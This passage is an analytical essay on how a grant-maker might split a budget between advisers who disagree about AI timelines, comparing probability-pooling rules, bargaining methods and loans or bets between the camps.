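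The log score matters to the invented funder because, with logarithmic returns, the good it does is ln(100p) if AI arrives early and ln(100(1 − p)) if it arrives later. Whenever AI arrives, spending by the two-period logarithmic pool does as much good as following a randomly chosen camp's plan with a 41% larger budget. For the linear pool, the equivalent budget increase is 59% if AI arrives early and 30% if it arrives later. A cautious funder might prefer the logarithmic split for its better worst case, but a funder that thinks each camp equally likely to be right would expect to do more good with the linear split.

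### Rival models or separate evidence

One proposed compromise is to use the linear pool when exactly one forecaster's model is right, and the logarithmic pool when each forecaster holds separate evidence. The advice for the first case is sound. If the funder thinks one camp has the right model, has no idea which, and learns nothing more from the other camp, then the right figure is equally likely to be 80% or 10%, and the funder's credence should be the average, 45%.

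Dietrich and List argue that logarithmic pooling suits people who have the same information but interpret it differently. When people hold separate evidence, the group should combine all of it, and the result can fall outside the range of the individual credences. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives a simple example. Two experts start at 50%, find independent evidence, and each drop to 25%. Their combined credence should be 10%. If they had both started at 10% and risen to 25%, it should be 50%. Linear and logarithmic pooling would both give 25% in each case.

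Dietrich and List recommend multiplicative pooling for such cases, which requires knowing each person's starting credence. Suppose the two camps started with the same credence in early arrival, and then each found evidence of its own. If they started at 50%, the combined credence is 31%. If they started at 20%, it is 64%. If they started at 10%, the long camp's credence hasn't changed, so the short camp's evidence counts in full and the combined credence is 80%. Few advisers could say what their credence was before they had any evidence, and the funder's budget would depend heavily on that number.

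The logarithmic pool can still approximate the result of sharing evidence. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, describe two people who start with the same view of a coin. One sees 70 heads in 100 tosses, and the other sees 30 heads in a different 100. If they shared their data, they would have 100 heads in 200 tosses. If they use the logarithmic pool on their credences about the coin's bias, they end up with the credences they would have had after seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses. This moves them in the right direction but loses half the evidence. The linear pool does worse, because it leaves one hump of probability near 70% heads and another near 30%, with almost nothing in the middle, where the combined data would put most of the probability.

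Multiplying would have kept all 200 tosses, but only if the two people pooled once. If they keep tossing and pooling, multiplying counts the early tosses again each time, while the logarithmic pool keeps the proportion of heads correct. Multiplying would cause the same problem for a funder that asks its advisers every year, after they have absorbed last year's average.

The linear pool of the two camps' timelines also has two humps, one before 2031 and one after 2040. Most of the evidence about timelines is public, and the camps differ mainly over how to read it. The short camp's forecast is roughly right if AI research becomes the feedback loop that Kokotajlo expects and Erdil doubts, and the long camp's is roughly right if it doesn't. A sensible person who couldn't decide between the camps would therefore have a forecast with two humps. That shape would be a mistake if each camp had instead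 seen a random half of the evidence.

This favours the linear pool for timeline camps, though not decisively. Each camp's credences already include some doubt about its own model, so it isn't quite true that one camp is right and the other wrong. Some advisers also have evidence they can't share. Dietrich and List conclude that linear pooling is defensible as a fair procedure but not as a way of tracking the truth. Part of their case is that the linear pool doesn't update properly, but a funder can largely fix this by changing the weights as evidence comes in. A funder that has to compare grants across many periods would find it harder to fix the logarithmic pool's dependence on how outcomes are grouped.

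### Averaging dates, extremising and keeping the range

Quantile averaging can suit advisers who find it easier to give dates than probabilities. It takes the year by which each adviser thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will have arrived, averages those years, and does the same for 20%, 30% and so on. In the example, the long camp doesn't reach 20% until the end of 2040, so even if the short camp reaches it within weeks, the average of the two dates is after 2033. The pooled chance of arrival by the end of 2030 is therefore below 20%, and with logarithmic returns fast projects get less than $20M, compared with $45M under the linear pool. The method fails if an adviser thinks AI may never arrive, because the later quantiles then have no date.

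Extremising moves a pooled probability further from 50%, usually by raising the odds to a power greater than 1. With a power of 2, a probability of 40% (odds of 2/3) becomes 31% (odds of 4/9). The rationale is that a group can know more than any of its members. Dietrich and List argue that if several experts each reach 90% from their own independent evidence, the group should go above 90%. For two advisers, a power of 2 gives the same result as combining separate evidence from a starting point of 50%. If the camps had instead started at 20%, combining their evidence should have moved the funder up from 40% to 64%. If the camps share most of their evidence, extremising counts it more than once.

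Elkin and Pettigrew compare five rules on eight properties, including the ones above, and find that only one rule has all eight. It keeps every adviser's credences instead of averaging them. The funder would then have credences of 80% and 10%, and would take a bet only if no adviser expected to lose by it. With logarithmic returns, both camps agree that the funder should spend between $10M and $80M on fast projects. Within that range, any change that one camp likes makes the plan worse for the other, and the rule gives the funder no way to choose.

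## The case for giving each camp its own budget

A funder that keeps its advisers' credences separate can work out that fast projects should get between $10M and $80M, but not the exact amount. Giving each camp its own budget produces an exact amount without anyone having to agree on a probability. Grant-makers and philosophers developed this approach mainly for disputes about values, so the case for using it here depends on how similar disputes about timelines are to disputes about values.

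### Karnofsky's reasons for dividing the money

In 2018 Karnofsky expected that judging all of Open Philanthropy's grants by one measure would put nearly all its money behind a single worldview. He preferred to give each worldview its own budget and its own standard for a good grant.

One of Karnofsky's reasons for separate budgets was the lack of a common unit of good. Suppose a funder thinks it equally likely that a chicken counts for 1% as much as a human and that it counts for nothing. If the unit is human welfare, a chicken is worth 0.5% of a human on average, and chickens get most of the money because they are so cheap to help. If the unit is chicken welfare, a human is worth 100 chickens on one view and an astronomical number on the other, so the average is astronomical and humans get the money. The credences are the same either way, and Karnofsky saw no clear principle for choosing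 the unit.

Timeline camps can measure good in the same unit, so they don't face the problem of comparing value across moral theories. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) defend bargaining between moral theories in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, but they point out that factual uncertainty normally comes with a shared scale, such as the dollars a gambler might win or lose.

Karnofsky also worried about begging the question. Some people ignore animals because they distrust explicit estimates of how much a chicken matters, and a funder that handles their distrust by putting a probability on it is using the method they object to. This worry partly applies to timelines. A long-camp adviser who thinks any figure for 2030 is made up would object to a procedure that requires one, but she can express most of her distrust by giving early arrival a low credence. Dividing the money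 doesn't avoid the difficulty either, because somebody still has to decide how much her camp gets. Karnofsky suggested basing a worldview's share on something like the probability that one would endorse it after long reflection, which is just as hard to estimate.

His "outlier opportunities" principle is that a funder should take a rare chance to do enormous good by one worldview's standards if doing so sacrifices only a modest amount of good by another's. He imagined $100M going to campaigns for cage-free hens, which on his assumptions did 2,500 times as much good per dollar as the best ordinary charities for people. He then imagined a chance to help people 1,000 times as cheaply as usual. The hen campaigns would still do more good per dollar, but he felt a strong pull towards funding the chance to help people.

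A funder that averages its camps' timelines rarely has to turn down a project that would be exceptionally good in one scenario. If the pooled credences are 45% for early arrival and 55% for late arrival, a fast project wins when its value under early arrival is more than about 1.2 times the slow project's value under late arrival. Even if the pooled credence in early arrival were only 5%, the fast project would win if that ratio were above 19.

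Diminishing returns also help more with disagreements about timelines than with those about worldviews. Cotra, who worked on dividing Open Philanthropy's money, explained in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be* that people focused on the long-run future may think it is 10 to 30 orders of magnitude larger than the present. However much they have already spent on it, they will never think the next dollar should go to people alive today. In contrast, the short camp would willingly spend $20M on slow projects, and the long camp $10M on fast ones.

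### Agreements made behind a veil of ignorance

Karnofsky's remaining idea was a fairness agreement, in which the funder honours a deal that people with different worldviews would have made before they knew certain facts. In Cotra's example, the holders of three worldviews each get a third of the money while they know nothing relevant about the world. They then discover that the biggest threat to humanity is an asteroid with a one in 10 million chance of hitting. The people focused on the long-run future would have agreed beforehand to take less money in a world this safe in exchange for more in a dangerous one, so it would seem unfair for them to keep a full third.

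The difficulty is deciding what the parties are supposed not to know. Cotra pointed out that it is hard to say whether the world has more factory-farmed animals, or more stars, than one should have expected. If the imaginary deal were made at the beginning of the universe, people focused on the long-run future would trade away almost all their influence in small universes to control the largest one. She preferred to start from what staff at Open Philanthropy and GiveWell, the charity evaluator it grew out of, believed in about 2010, and to favour causes that had since surprised them. She suggested that fairness agreements should govern perhaps a quarter of the money.

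Timeline camps can use this idea more easily, because dated forecasts show what people expected. Suppose the two camps would have agreed in January 2026 to move money to the short camp if AI research sped up unexpectedly. Even the long camp could have accepted this, since a speed-up would also raise its own credence in early arrival. After METR's report, the short camp would then get more than $50M. The choice of date still matters, because the short camp would get nothing extra if the imaginary agreement dated from after the report.

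But when camps share a goal, such an agreement has much the same effect as giving more weight to whichever camp predicted better. A funder that averages credences can do that too. Camps can also make real deals that depend on future events, without a veil of ignorance.

### Spending some money on the other side's forecast

In an online discussion a few years ago, one commenter argued for dividing a funder's budget over disagreement about AI timelines. The commenter believed that Open Philanthropy's timelines were two to three times longer than the median safety researcher's, and suspected that funders attributed the gap to selection, since people who expect AI soon are more likely to become safety researchers. But selection affects funders too, because the job favours generalists who find economic arguments persuasive. The commenter wanted Open Philanthropy to investigate the disagreement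 and, at a minimum, to spend some of its budget on the hypothesis that the safety researchers were right.

This is a good reason not to ignore the researchers, but a separate budget may do less for their view than averaging would. Suppose the invented funder's staff are the long camp, and they give 20% of the money, or $20M, to outside researchers from the short camp, who spend it all on fast projects. The staff think fast projects should get only $10M, so they add nothing. If the researchers had instead had a 20% weight in the linear pool, fast projects would have received $24M. Separate budgets give fast projects more money than the linear pool does only if the short camp's share is above a third.

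### The moral parliament

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, suggested the moral parliament in 2006 and developed it with Ord. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) sets it out formally for a person who is unsure which moral theory is correct. Each theory gets imaginary delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it, and the delegates bargain, then vote.

Under majority rule, delegates for a theory with 51% of the credence could ignore everyone else. Newberry and Ord therefore prefer proportional chances voting, which gives each option a chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Since even a small minority might win, the majority has a reason to offer it something.

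In the funder's parliament, each camp has half the delegates. If all delegates vote for their own camp's favourite plan, fast projects have a 50% chance of getting $80M and a 50% chance of getting $10M. Because returns diminish, both camps prefer any split that gives fast projects between about $25M and $61M over this gamble, so they have a reason to agree on one and vote for it.

In Newberry and Ord's proposal, the delegates bargain as if the lottery will decide the matter, but the option with the most votes wins. This prevents a very unpopular option from winning by luck. We can stipulate that imaginary delegates don't know the lottery won't be held, but a funder's advisers are real, and Newberry and Ord accept that real delegates would work it out. If 60 of 100 delegates came from the short camp and knew that the option with the most votes would win, they could vote for $80M and refuse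 to bargain.

Parliaments can also produce inconsistent choices. With three equally weighted theories, one majority of delegates might prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A. This can't happen in the example, because the advisers are choosing a single number and each likes a split less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. It could happen if they had to divide the money among three kinds of project.

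A more basic objection is that a parliament suits disputes about values, while timelines are a factual question that people can investigate. Supporters of these methods for moral questions largely agree. Newberry and Ord say expected utility theory, which weights outcomes by their probability, is largely unchallenged for factual uncertainty. Kaczmarek and colleagues think compromise is a more attractive aim under moral uncertainty than under factual uncertainty. Open Philanthropy treated timelines as a research question. When it was deciding in 2018 and early 2019 which worldviews and causes should grow most, timelines seemed to Cotra to be roughly the most urgent factual question that could affect the budget, so she wrote a report on them.

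Research may not settle the question in time, though. The funder can't wait until 2031 to find out whether the short camp was right, because fast projects will be useless by then. Another participant in the online discussion had spent months changing the settings in Cotra's model and traced their biggest disagreement with her to how much computation it would take to train transformative AI. They were still hoping for a vigorous debate about it.

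Urgency alone doesn't justify a parliament, because people already use probabilities to act before they know the facts. A better argument is that neither camp believes the pooled figure of 45%, which depends on a formula and weights that they may dispute. With separate budgets, each camp can at least act on its own credences. The drawback is that the budgets don't change with the evidence unless the funder changes them.

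### What the camps do with $50M each

Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine dividing a person's money among representatives of different moral theories, in proportion to the person's credence in each theory. The representatives spend their shares as they like and make deals only when both sides gain. The invented funder trusts its camps equally, so each camp would get $50M.

If each camp ignored the other, it would divide its $50M in the same proportions as it would divide the whole budget. The short camp would put $40M into fast projects and the long camp $5M, for a total of $45M, the same as under the linear pool. But the camps care about the total spent on each kind of project, so each has a reason to look at how the other is spending its money.

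Let s be the amount, in millions, that the short camp puts into fast projects, and l the amount that the long camp does. Each camp chooses its best response to the other:

- The short camp wants s + l to be 80. Since l can't be more than 50, the short camp always puts in at least 30.
- The long camp wants s + l to be 10. The short camp has already put in more than that, so l = 0 and the long camp spends everything on slow projects.
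- With l = 0, the short camp would like to put in 80 but has only 50, so s = 50.

Fast and slow projects therefore get $50M each. This is the only outcome that neither camp can improve on by changing its own spending.

The camps can't both gain by simply agreeing on a different split either. Every split that gives fast projects between $10M and $80M is Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other split is better for one camp and no worse for the other. Choosing between two splits at random wouldn't help, because returns diminish, so both camps would prefer the average of the two. To find a deal that benefits both, the camps would have to trade across time or make payments depend on events.

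The short camp values the $50M split as much as $82M spent its own way, and the long camp values it as much as $69M spent its own way. Under the linear pool the figures were $77M and $75M, so the short camp does better with separate budgets than with the pool.

Some grants leave room for a simple deal, as when both camps preferred hiring two safety researchers to testing models and training students. Kaczmarek and colleagues give a starker example, in which one moral theory favours paying for fertility treatment and another favours contraception. If each theory's representatives spend half the money, their efforts cancel out, and buying malaria bed nets would be better according to both theories.

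Separate budgets also keep the funder's money spread out when returns are constant. Each kind of project still gets $50M, whereas a funder using the linear pool would put everything into slow projects. If a million dollars on the right kind of project achieves one unit of good, the pooled credences give an expected 50 units from separate budgets and 55 from funding only slow projects. That is a fairly small loss for a funder that doubts its weights.

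The larger drawback of separate budgets is that the allocation hardly responds to what the advisers believe. As long as the short camp's budget is between $10M and $80M, funding for fast projects exactly equals that budget. If the long camp raised its credence in early arrival from 10% to 40%, the linear pool would increase funding for fast projects from $45M to $60M, while separate budgets would leave it at $50M.

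The same happens if both camps read the report that triples their odds of early arrival. The funder can take account of it only by changing the budgets. Raiffa's method would raise the short camp's share to 68%, giving fast projects $68M, compared with $71M under the linear pool. A funder that divides its money should therefore review the shares when important evidence arrives, although specialist staff find stable budgets easier to plan around.

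### What happens if the camps can't agree

If each camp has its own $50M, it can spend that money alone when the two fail to agree. Economists call the outcome without a deal the disagreement point, and it affects what each side can demand. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the deal that maximises the product of the parties' gains over that point. For a given total, the product is higher when the gains are more even. Gains of 4 and 4 give 16, while gains of 2 and 6 give 12.

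Nash showed that his solution is the only one that meets four conditions:

- No other deal is better for one party and at least as good for the rest.
- Parties in identical positions get equal results.
- Changing the scale on which one party measures value makes no difference.
- Removing a deal that the parties would not have chosen makes no difference.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply a version with unequal weights to moral theories. For the funder's camps, it chooses the x that maximises

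(V_S(x) − d_S)ʷ (V_L(x) − d_L)¹⁻ʷ.

Here x is the amount allocated to fast projects, V_S(x) and V_L(x) are the values of that split under the short and long camps' credences, d_S and d_L are the corresponding values of the disagreement point, and w is the short camp's weight. If the camps have equal weights, the funder can ignore the exponents and maximise the ordinary product.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's main difficulty is that nobody knows what the disagreement point should be. Moral theories don't really negotiate, so there is no fact about what would happen if their talks failed. One option they consider is the random dictator, in which chance decides which theory's favourite plan to follow. For the funder, this means tossing a coin to decide which camp controls all $100M.

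The short camp values its own plan at 4.10 and the long camp's at 2.74, so the coin toss is worth the average, 3.42. The long camp values its own plan at 4.28 and the short camp's at 3.13, so to it the coin toss is worth 3.71. At x = 42, the short camp's value is 0.8 ln 42 + 0.2 ln 58, or 3.80, a gain of 0.38. The long camp's is 0.1 ln 42 + 0.9 ln 58, or 4.03, a gain of 0.32. Other splits give a smaller product:

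| Fast projects | Short camp's gain | Long camp's gain | Product of gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $35M | 0.256 | 0.405 | 0.104 |
| $40M | 0.347 | 0.347 | 0.120 |
| $42M | 0.379 | 0.321 | 0.122 |
| $45M | 0.423 | 0.280 | 0.119 |
| $50M | 0.489 | 0.205 | 0.100 |

The Nash bargaining solution is therefore about $42M for fast projects and $58M for slow ones. From there, moving another million to fast projects would increase the short camp's gain and reduce the long camp's by about 4% each. Both camps do much better with this split than with the coin toss. The short camp values the toss as much as $51M spent its own way, and the split as much as $74M. For the long camp, the figures are $56M and $78M.

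Fast projects get less than half because the short camp would be hurt more by losing the toss. By its own credences, the short camp would be worse off by 1.36 if it lost control of the money, while the long camp would be worse off by 1.15. The long camp can therefore hold out for a larger share.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also consider using the worst outcome for each party. If the funder considers only Pareto-efficient splits, each camp's worst outcome is the other's favourite plan, and the solution is again about $42M. If it also considers spending nothing on one kind of project, the worst value is minus infinity and the formula gives no answer.

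A real funder may have a more obvious disagreement point, such as last year's budget. If fast projects got $20M last year, they will get $20M again, because no other split is better for both camps. The choice of disagreement point is therefore substantive, since it alone accounts for the difference between $20M, $42M and $50M.

For money, equal budgets seem the more natural fallback, since each camp can spend its half without anyone's permission. Kaczmarek and colleagues use such shares for divisible resources and lottery tickets for indivisible choices, such as whether to push a man in front of a trolley to save two others. They disagree among themselves about whether settling the trolley case by lottery would be acceptable. A funder might similarly fall back on a coin toss when it has to appoint one director or decide whether to support a law, but it has little reason to do so with $100M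 that it can divide.

### How much is at stake, and in how many negotiations

Bargaining ignores any difference in how much the camps think is at stake. Suppose the long camp decides that, regardless of when AI arrives, all the grants do only a tenth as much good as the short camp thinks. A funder that averaged the camps' expected values would then give fast projects $74M, because the long camp would think little depends on the choice. The bargaining results would remain $50M and $42M.

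With moral theories, ignoring the stakes prevents what philosophers call fanaticism, in which a theory that someone barely believes dictates their choices because the stakes would be enormous if it were true. Kaczmarek and colleagues give the example of a religion in which a donation could save a soul from eternal damnation. But how much good a grant does is partly a factual question, and the funder should use any evidence the camps have about it. Ignoring the stakes is more helpful when the funder suspects that a camp is exaggerating them.

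Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one version of maximising expected value, even for moral uncertainty. One of their objections is that when returns are constant, dividing the money is no better under the Nash solution than tossing a coin for all of it. They doubt that people who want to divide their donations would be just as happy with a coin toss. This objection matters less to the invented funder, because with logarithmic returns both camps strictly prefer a divided budget to a coin toss.

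Their other main objection, the problem of small worlds, applies to any funder that bargains. The result can depend on whether the parties negotiate about decisions separately or together. Suppose the funder is considering an office near an AI company and a ten-year fellowship. The short camp thinks the office would achieve 10 units of good and the fellowship would waste 1. The long camp thinks the reverse. If they negotiate about each project separately, they have nothing to trade, because one camp wants it and the other doesn't. They fall back on a coin toss for each project, which gives each camp an expected total of 4.5 units. If they negotiate about the projects together, they approve both, and each camp expects 9 units.

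Combining more decisions creates more chances to trade, but nobody can negotiate about everything they will ever do. Newberry and Ord face the same difficulty with their parliament and recommend using common sense about when to convene it. Kaczmarek and colleagues propose including whatever plans a person can decide on at the time. For a funder, that probably means the camps should negotiate over the whole annual budget instead of one grant at a time.

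## Loans and bets between the camps

Within a single year, the camps in the example can't both gain by agreeing on a different split of the $100M. Over several years they can both gain by trading, because the short camp thinks money will probably be useless after 2030, while the long camp thinks it will probably be as useful as it is now. The short camp can promise later money, which it hardly values, in exchange for money now.

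### Kinds of deal

In a compromise, both camps fund a project that is neither's favourite, as when they hire two safety researchers instead of one camp paying for testing and the other for doctoral students. If the camps have equal budgets and returns don't diminish, a compromise is usually worthwhile only if each camp thinks the shared project is at least half as good as its own favourite, because the shared project gets twice the money. Hiring the researchers easily meets this condition, at 7 units of good compared with 8 and 9 for the favourites.

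In a trade, each side gives up something the other dislikes, as when supporters of fertility treatment and supporters of contraception both buy bed nets instead. Timeline camps have fewer such conflicts, though a loud campaign by the short camp could make the long camp lose contacts at AI companies that it needs for slower work.

The camps also share donors, staff and a reputation. A public failure by one could cost the other money, so each has some reason to keep its promises and help the other succeed.

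Two camps can make wagers and loans even if they have no project they both like and their projects don't conflict. In a wager, the parties agree to move money once they learn something about the world. Suppose one group of grant-makers works on AI and expects rapid progress, while another works on global health and doubts it. The global health group could hand over part of its budget now, and the AI group could return a larger amount if rapid progress fails to appear. A loan makes sense when one group's projects are urgent and the other's would do nearly as much good later. Deals between timeline camps are usually both wagers and loans, because repayment is worth something only if AI hasn't arrived.

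### What a loan is worth to each camp

Suppose the long camp lends the short camp $10M at the start of 2027. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by the start of 2031, the short camp repays the loan, plus something extra, from its later budget. The simplest calculation makes these assumptions:

- A dollar spent now does the same good whenever AI arrives, as money for a safety researcher might.
- A dollar spent after 2030 does as much good as a dollar now if AI hasn't arrived, and none if it has.
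- Returns don't diminish over the size of the loan, and savings earn no interest.
- The short camp always repays.
- Each camp counts only the good that its own money does.

The short camp gives a 20% chance that AI won't have arrived, so it values a promise to repay $20M at $4M. It gains from borrowing $10M as long as the repayment is less than $50M, or 5 times the loan. The long camp puts that chance at 90%, so it gains from lending the $10M if the repayment is more than $11.1M, or 1.11 times the loan.

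| Repayment in 2031 if AI hasn't arrived | Short camp's expected gain | Long camp's expected gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $11.1M | $7.8M | $0 |
| $20M | $6M | $8M |
| $30M | $4M | $17M |
| $50M | $0 | $35M |

These limits equal annual interest of about 3% and 50% over four years. The Nash bargaining solution is a repayment of about $31M, halfway between the lowest and highest repayments.

The range is narrower if the camps can invest or borrow elsewhere. If the long camp could earn 5% a year by investing the money, it would want at least $12.2M back. If the short camp could borrow from a bank at 10% a year, it wouldn't agree to repay more than about $14.6M.

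Diminishing returns limit the size of the loan. Suppose each camp has $50M to spend now and another $50M for after 2030, with logarithmic returns in both periods. Each further million the short camp borrows is worth less to it, and each further million it repays is a greater loss. If the camps trade at a single rate that suits both, the short camp borrows about $11M and repays about $24M.

### Why the money has to come first

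In an ordinary bet, the loser pays once the result is known. If the long camp promised the short camp $20M on the day transformative AI arrived, the short camp would get the money just as its projects stopped being useful. The long camp therefore has to pay in advance, while the short camp can still influence what happens, and get its money back if transformative AI doesn't arrive.

In January 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan made a bet of this form with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects uncontrolled AI to destroy humanity. Under the terms in Caplan (2017), Caplan paid $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that is not aligned with human aims has ended the world before 1 January 2030. The world does not count as ended if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface.

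This bet is weak evidence of how likely either man thought the end of the world was. Doubling money over 13 years is a return of about 5.5% a year after inflation, and Caplan saw the deal mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below that. The economist Scott Sumner commented that, apart from the publicity, it was just a loan. Yudkowsky said that he had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, and that he wanted to exploit Caplan's record to help the world survive. He said the bet didn't necessarily reflect a strong view.

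*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes the same kind of deal, but at a much higher cost to the pessimist. Caplan paid Greg Colbourn $250, and Colbourn will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives until 2030. Since the money doubles in less than four years, Colbourn is paying real interest of more than 19% a year. Caplan argues that people who really expected AI to kill everyone would borrow heavily to enjoy their last years, and says he has never met one who claimed to. The short camp has a better reason to borrow than a private borrower, who can only spend the money on a more pleasant few years, because it would spend the money on reducing the risk.

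Bets that pay on arrival can still work for people who expect money to remain useful afterwards. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, agreed in August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that US real GDP per person will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and one other person staked $240,000 that it won't. MacAskill's side gains on average if the chance of such growth is above 20%, provided the winnings are still worth having in an economy changing that fast.

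The camps could also bet on an earlier sign, such as AI that can replace a company's human researchers. If that happened in 2028 and the long camp paid immediately, the short camp would still have time to spend the money. But the sign has to come early enough, and the camps have to agree on who decides whether it has happened. If they relied on a forecasting website, it could close, reword the question or announce a result years late. In the bet described in Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if AI brings dramatic economic change by the end of 2044, and Caplan himself judges whether it is plausible that the change has occurred. Two camps arguing over $20M would probably want a neutral judge.

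### Getting the money back

If AI hasn't arrived by 2031, the short camp will owe money just after its main forecast has failed, when the funder has good reason to cut its budget. If the funder adjusts the camps' shares by Raiffa's method, the short camp's share falls from 50% to 18%. It would then get $18M of another $100M, which isn't enough to repay the $20M it owes.

The short camp might also have the money but prefer to spend it on something else. If a dangerous new pandemic were spreading, advisers who cared about existential risk could sincerely believe that fighting it mattered more than keeping their promise. The long camp should allow for this risk when it sets its terms. If it thinks there is a 30% chance that the short camp won't repay, the smallest repayment it should accept on a $10M loan rises from $11.1M to $15.9M.

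Lending can also reduce the long camp's influence. Some of the money it lends could have paid for research and recruitment that would have strengthened its case for future budgets. If the short camp uses the loan to do impressive work, the funder may increase the short camp's share, and the long camp could end up with less money even after full repayment.

Separate donors have few ways to enforce such deals. The Caplan–Yudkowsky bet passes Yudkowsky's debt to his main heir if that heir inherits more than $200 from him. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, the up-front €10,000 went to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. A commenter suggested that using donations makes trust easier. The comments also raise the problem of how expensive it is to borrow elsewhere. One person could borrow only against cryptocurrency, at about 10% interest and with a risk of losing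 the collateral.

A single funder can solve much of this by recording the loan and subtracting the repayment before it gives the camps their 2031 budgets. It should decide in advance what counts as arrival and whether an emergency can postpone repayment. It should also decide whether the debt still stands if the camps' shares change, since otherwise the short camp could avoid repaying if its forecast proved wrong and its share shrank. The long camp still has to trust that the funder will exist in 2031 and that a new director will honour the agreement.

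### Patient and impatient funders

The camps may end up spending at different times even without a contract. In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, Trammell (2021) models funders who support the same public good, which benefits all of them no matter who pays. The funders differ only in their discount rates, which measure how much less they value later results. In the simplest versions of the model, the impatient funder does all the spending at first while the patient one invests, and later the patient funder does all the spending.

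The impatient funder has what Trammell calls a first-mover advantage. It can spend its whole budget early because it knows the patient funder will pay for later work. The patient funder then has even less reason to contribute early, since early work already has plenty of money. Waiting is especially valuable for a patient funder with a small share of the money. Its benefit from acting on its own discount rate, rather than spending as if it were impatient, typically grows without limit as its share shrinks towards zero.

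Timeline credences can act like discount rates. The short camp gives an 80% chance of arrival by the end of 2030. If the risk is constant over the four years from 2027, money has about a 33% chance of becoming useless each year. For the long camp, the figure is under 3%. The short camp would therefore spend early and the long camp would save, much as each camp put its whole $50M into a different kind of project in the last section's one-year game.

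The comparison fails in one respect, because Trammell's funders have different preferences that stay the same over time, whereas the camps disagree about a fact and will learn more about it. If AI hasn't arrived by 2031, the short camp will wish it had saved more, and it may have spent everything and be relying on the long camp's savings. With a loan, it at least gives up some of its later budget in return.

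When funders in Trammell's model can respond to each other's spending over time, many outcomes are possible, including some in which all of them could have done better. When they must commit to their spending in advance, there is always an alternative that would have been better for everyone. Bargaining could therefore help, but the model does not guarantee that the camps will find a good deal.

### Whether both camps really gain

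In the loan table, a repayment of $20M leaves the short camp $6M better off and the long camp $8M better off. Both camps gain only because they disagree about when AI will arrive, and at least one of them must be wrong.

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, illustrates the problem by imagining a poor country that could build a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some citizens want their traditional way of life to disappear and expect the bridge to destroy it. The rest want to preserve it and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but for conflicting reasons. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity, and thinks an outside organisation shouldn't treat it as a reason to pay for the bridge.

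The camps disagree only about a fact, whereas Mongin's citizens also disagree about values. An example in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) is closer to the camps' situation. Ann and Bill have a dollar each. Ann thinks there is a two in three chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and Bill thinks there is a one in three chance. They agree that Ann gets both dollars if it does and Bill gets both if it doesn't. Each now expects to have $1.33, although they have only two dollars between them.

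Economists usually approve of a deal if everyone involved prefers it. Gilboa and colleagues also require that everyone would still prefer it under some single set of probabilities, though the parties needn't actually share those beliefs. In another of their examples, Agnes gives her start-up a 90% chance of success but won't risk her own money. Barry gives it only 30%, but would invest $1M for half the profit. The deal passes because both would still want it if they agreed on 90%. It lets Agnes share the risk with someone more willing to bear it.

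Ann and Bill's bet and the loan both fail the test. With a repayment of $20M, the short camp gains only if the chance that AI won't have arrived is below 50%, and the long camp gains only if it is above 50%, so no single credence lets both gain. Changing the repayment only changes the threshold. Gilboa and colleagues prove that no pure bet can pass. A bet only moves money from one side to the other, so under any shared probabilities the two sides' expected gains add up to zero and can't both be positive.

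They find the case for restricting such bets especially strong for institutions that manage other people's money. This applies to the camps, which are spending the funder's money. If both camps would use the $10M to hire equally good researchers, the loan adds nothing to the funder's work. The funder hires the same number of researchers now and has the same total to spend in 2031, and the loan changes only which camp's budget the money is in.

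Gilboa and Samuelson, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, argue that the test may be too narrow for people who aren't Bayesian, roughly those who don't reduce all their uncertainty to definite probabilities. A long-camp adviser who thinks any number for 2030 is made up might be one of them. Another objection is that a deal can pass the test under probabilities that nobody involved believes. Gilboa and colleagues defend this by arguing that if some people must be wrong, they may all be wrong.

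Agreement about probabilities can mislead too. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball in secret and put it back. Someone then asks each whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Both say odd. A person would say that only after drawing a white ball, so an observer who hears both answers should conclude that they drew two, an even number. Mongin sees this as a reason to doubt the linear pool. It also gives the camps a reason to exchange evidence before they negotiate, because the two people would both change their minds if they told each other their answers.

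Loans can still move money to where it is more useful. In the earlier case where fast projects had the better opportunities in 2027 and slow ones in 2028, the long camp could lend the short camp $1M in 2027 and get $1M back in 2028. Both camps would gain whatever the probabilities are.

The $10M loan fails a stricter test, whatever the repayment. In *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2014) would require everyone to prefer a deal by each other's beliefs as well as their own. By the long camp's credences, the short camp gains only if it repays less than $11.1M, and the long camp has no reason to lend for so little.

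The two tests give different results for the $10M loan because each camp counts only the good done with its own money. If both camps counted all the good that the funder does, any deal they both preferred would pass both tests. They would want the same outcome, so a deal that looked better to both at their own credences in early arrival, 80% and 10%, would also look better at the pooled 45%.

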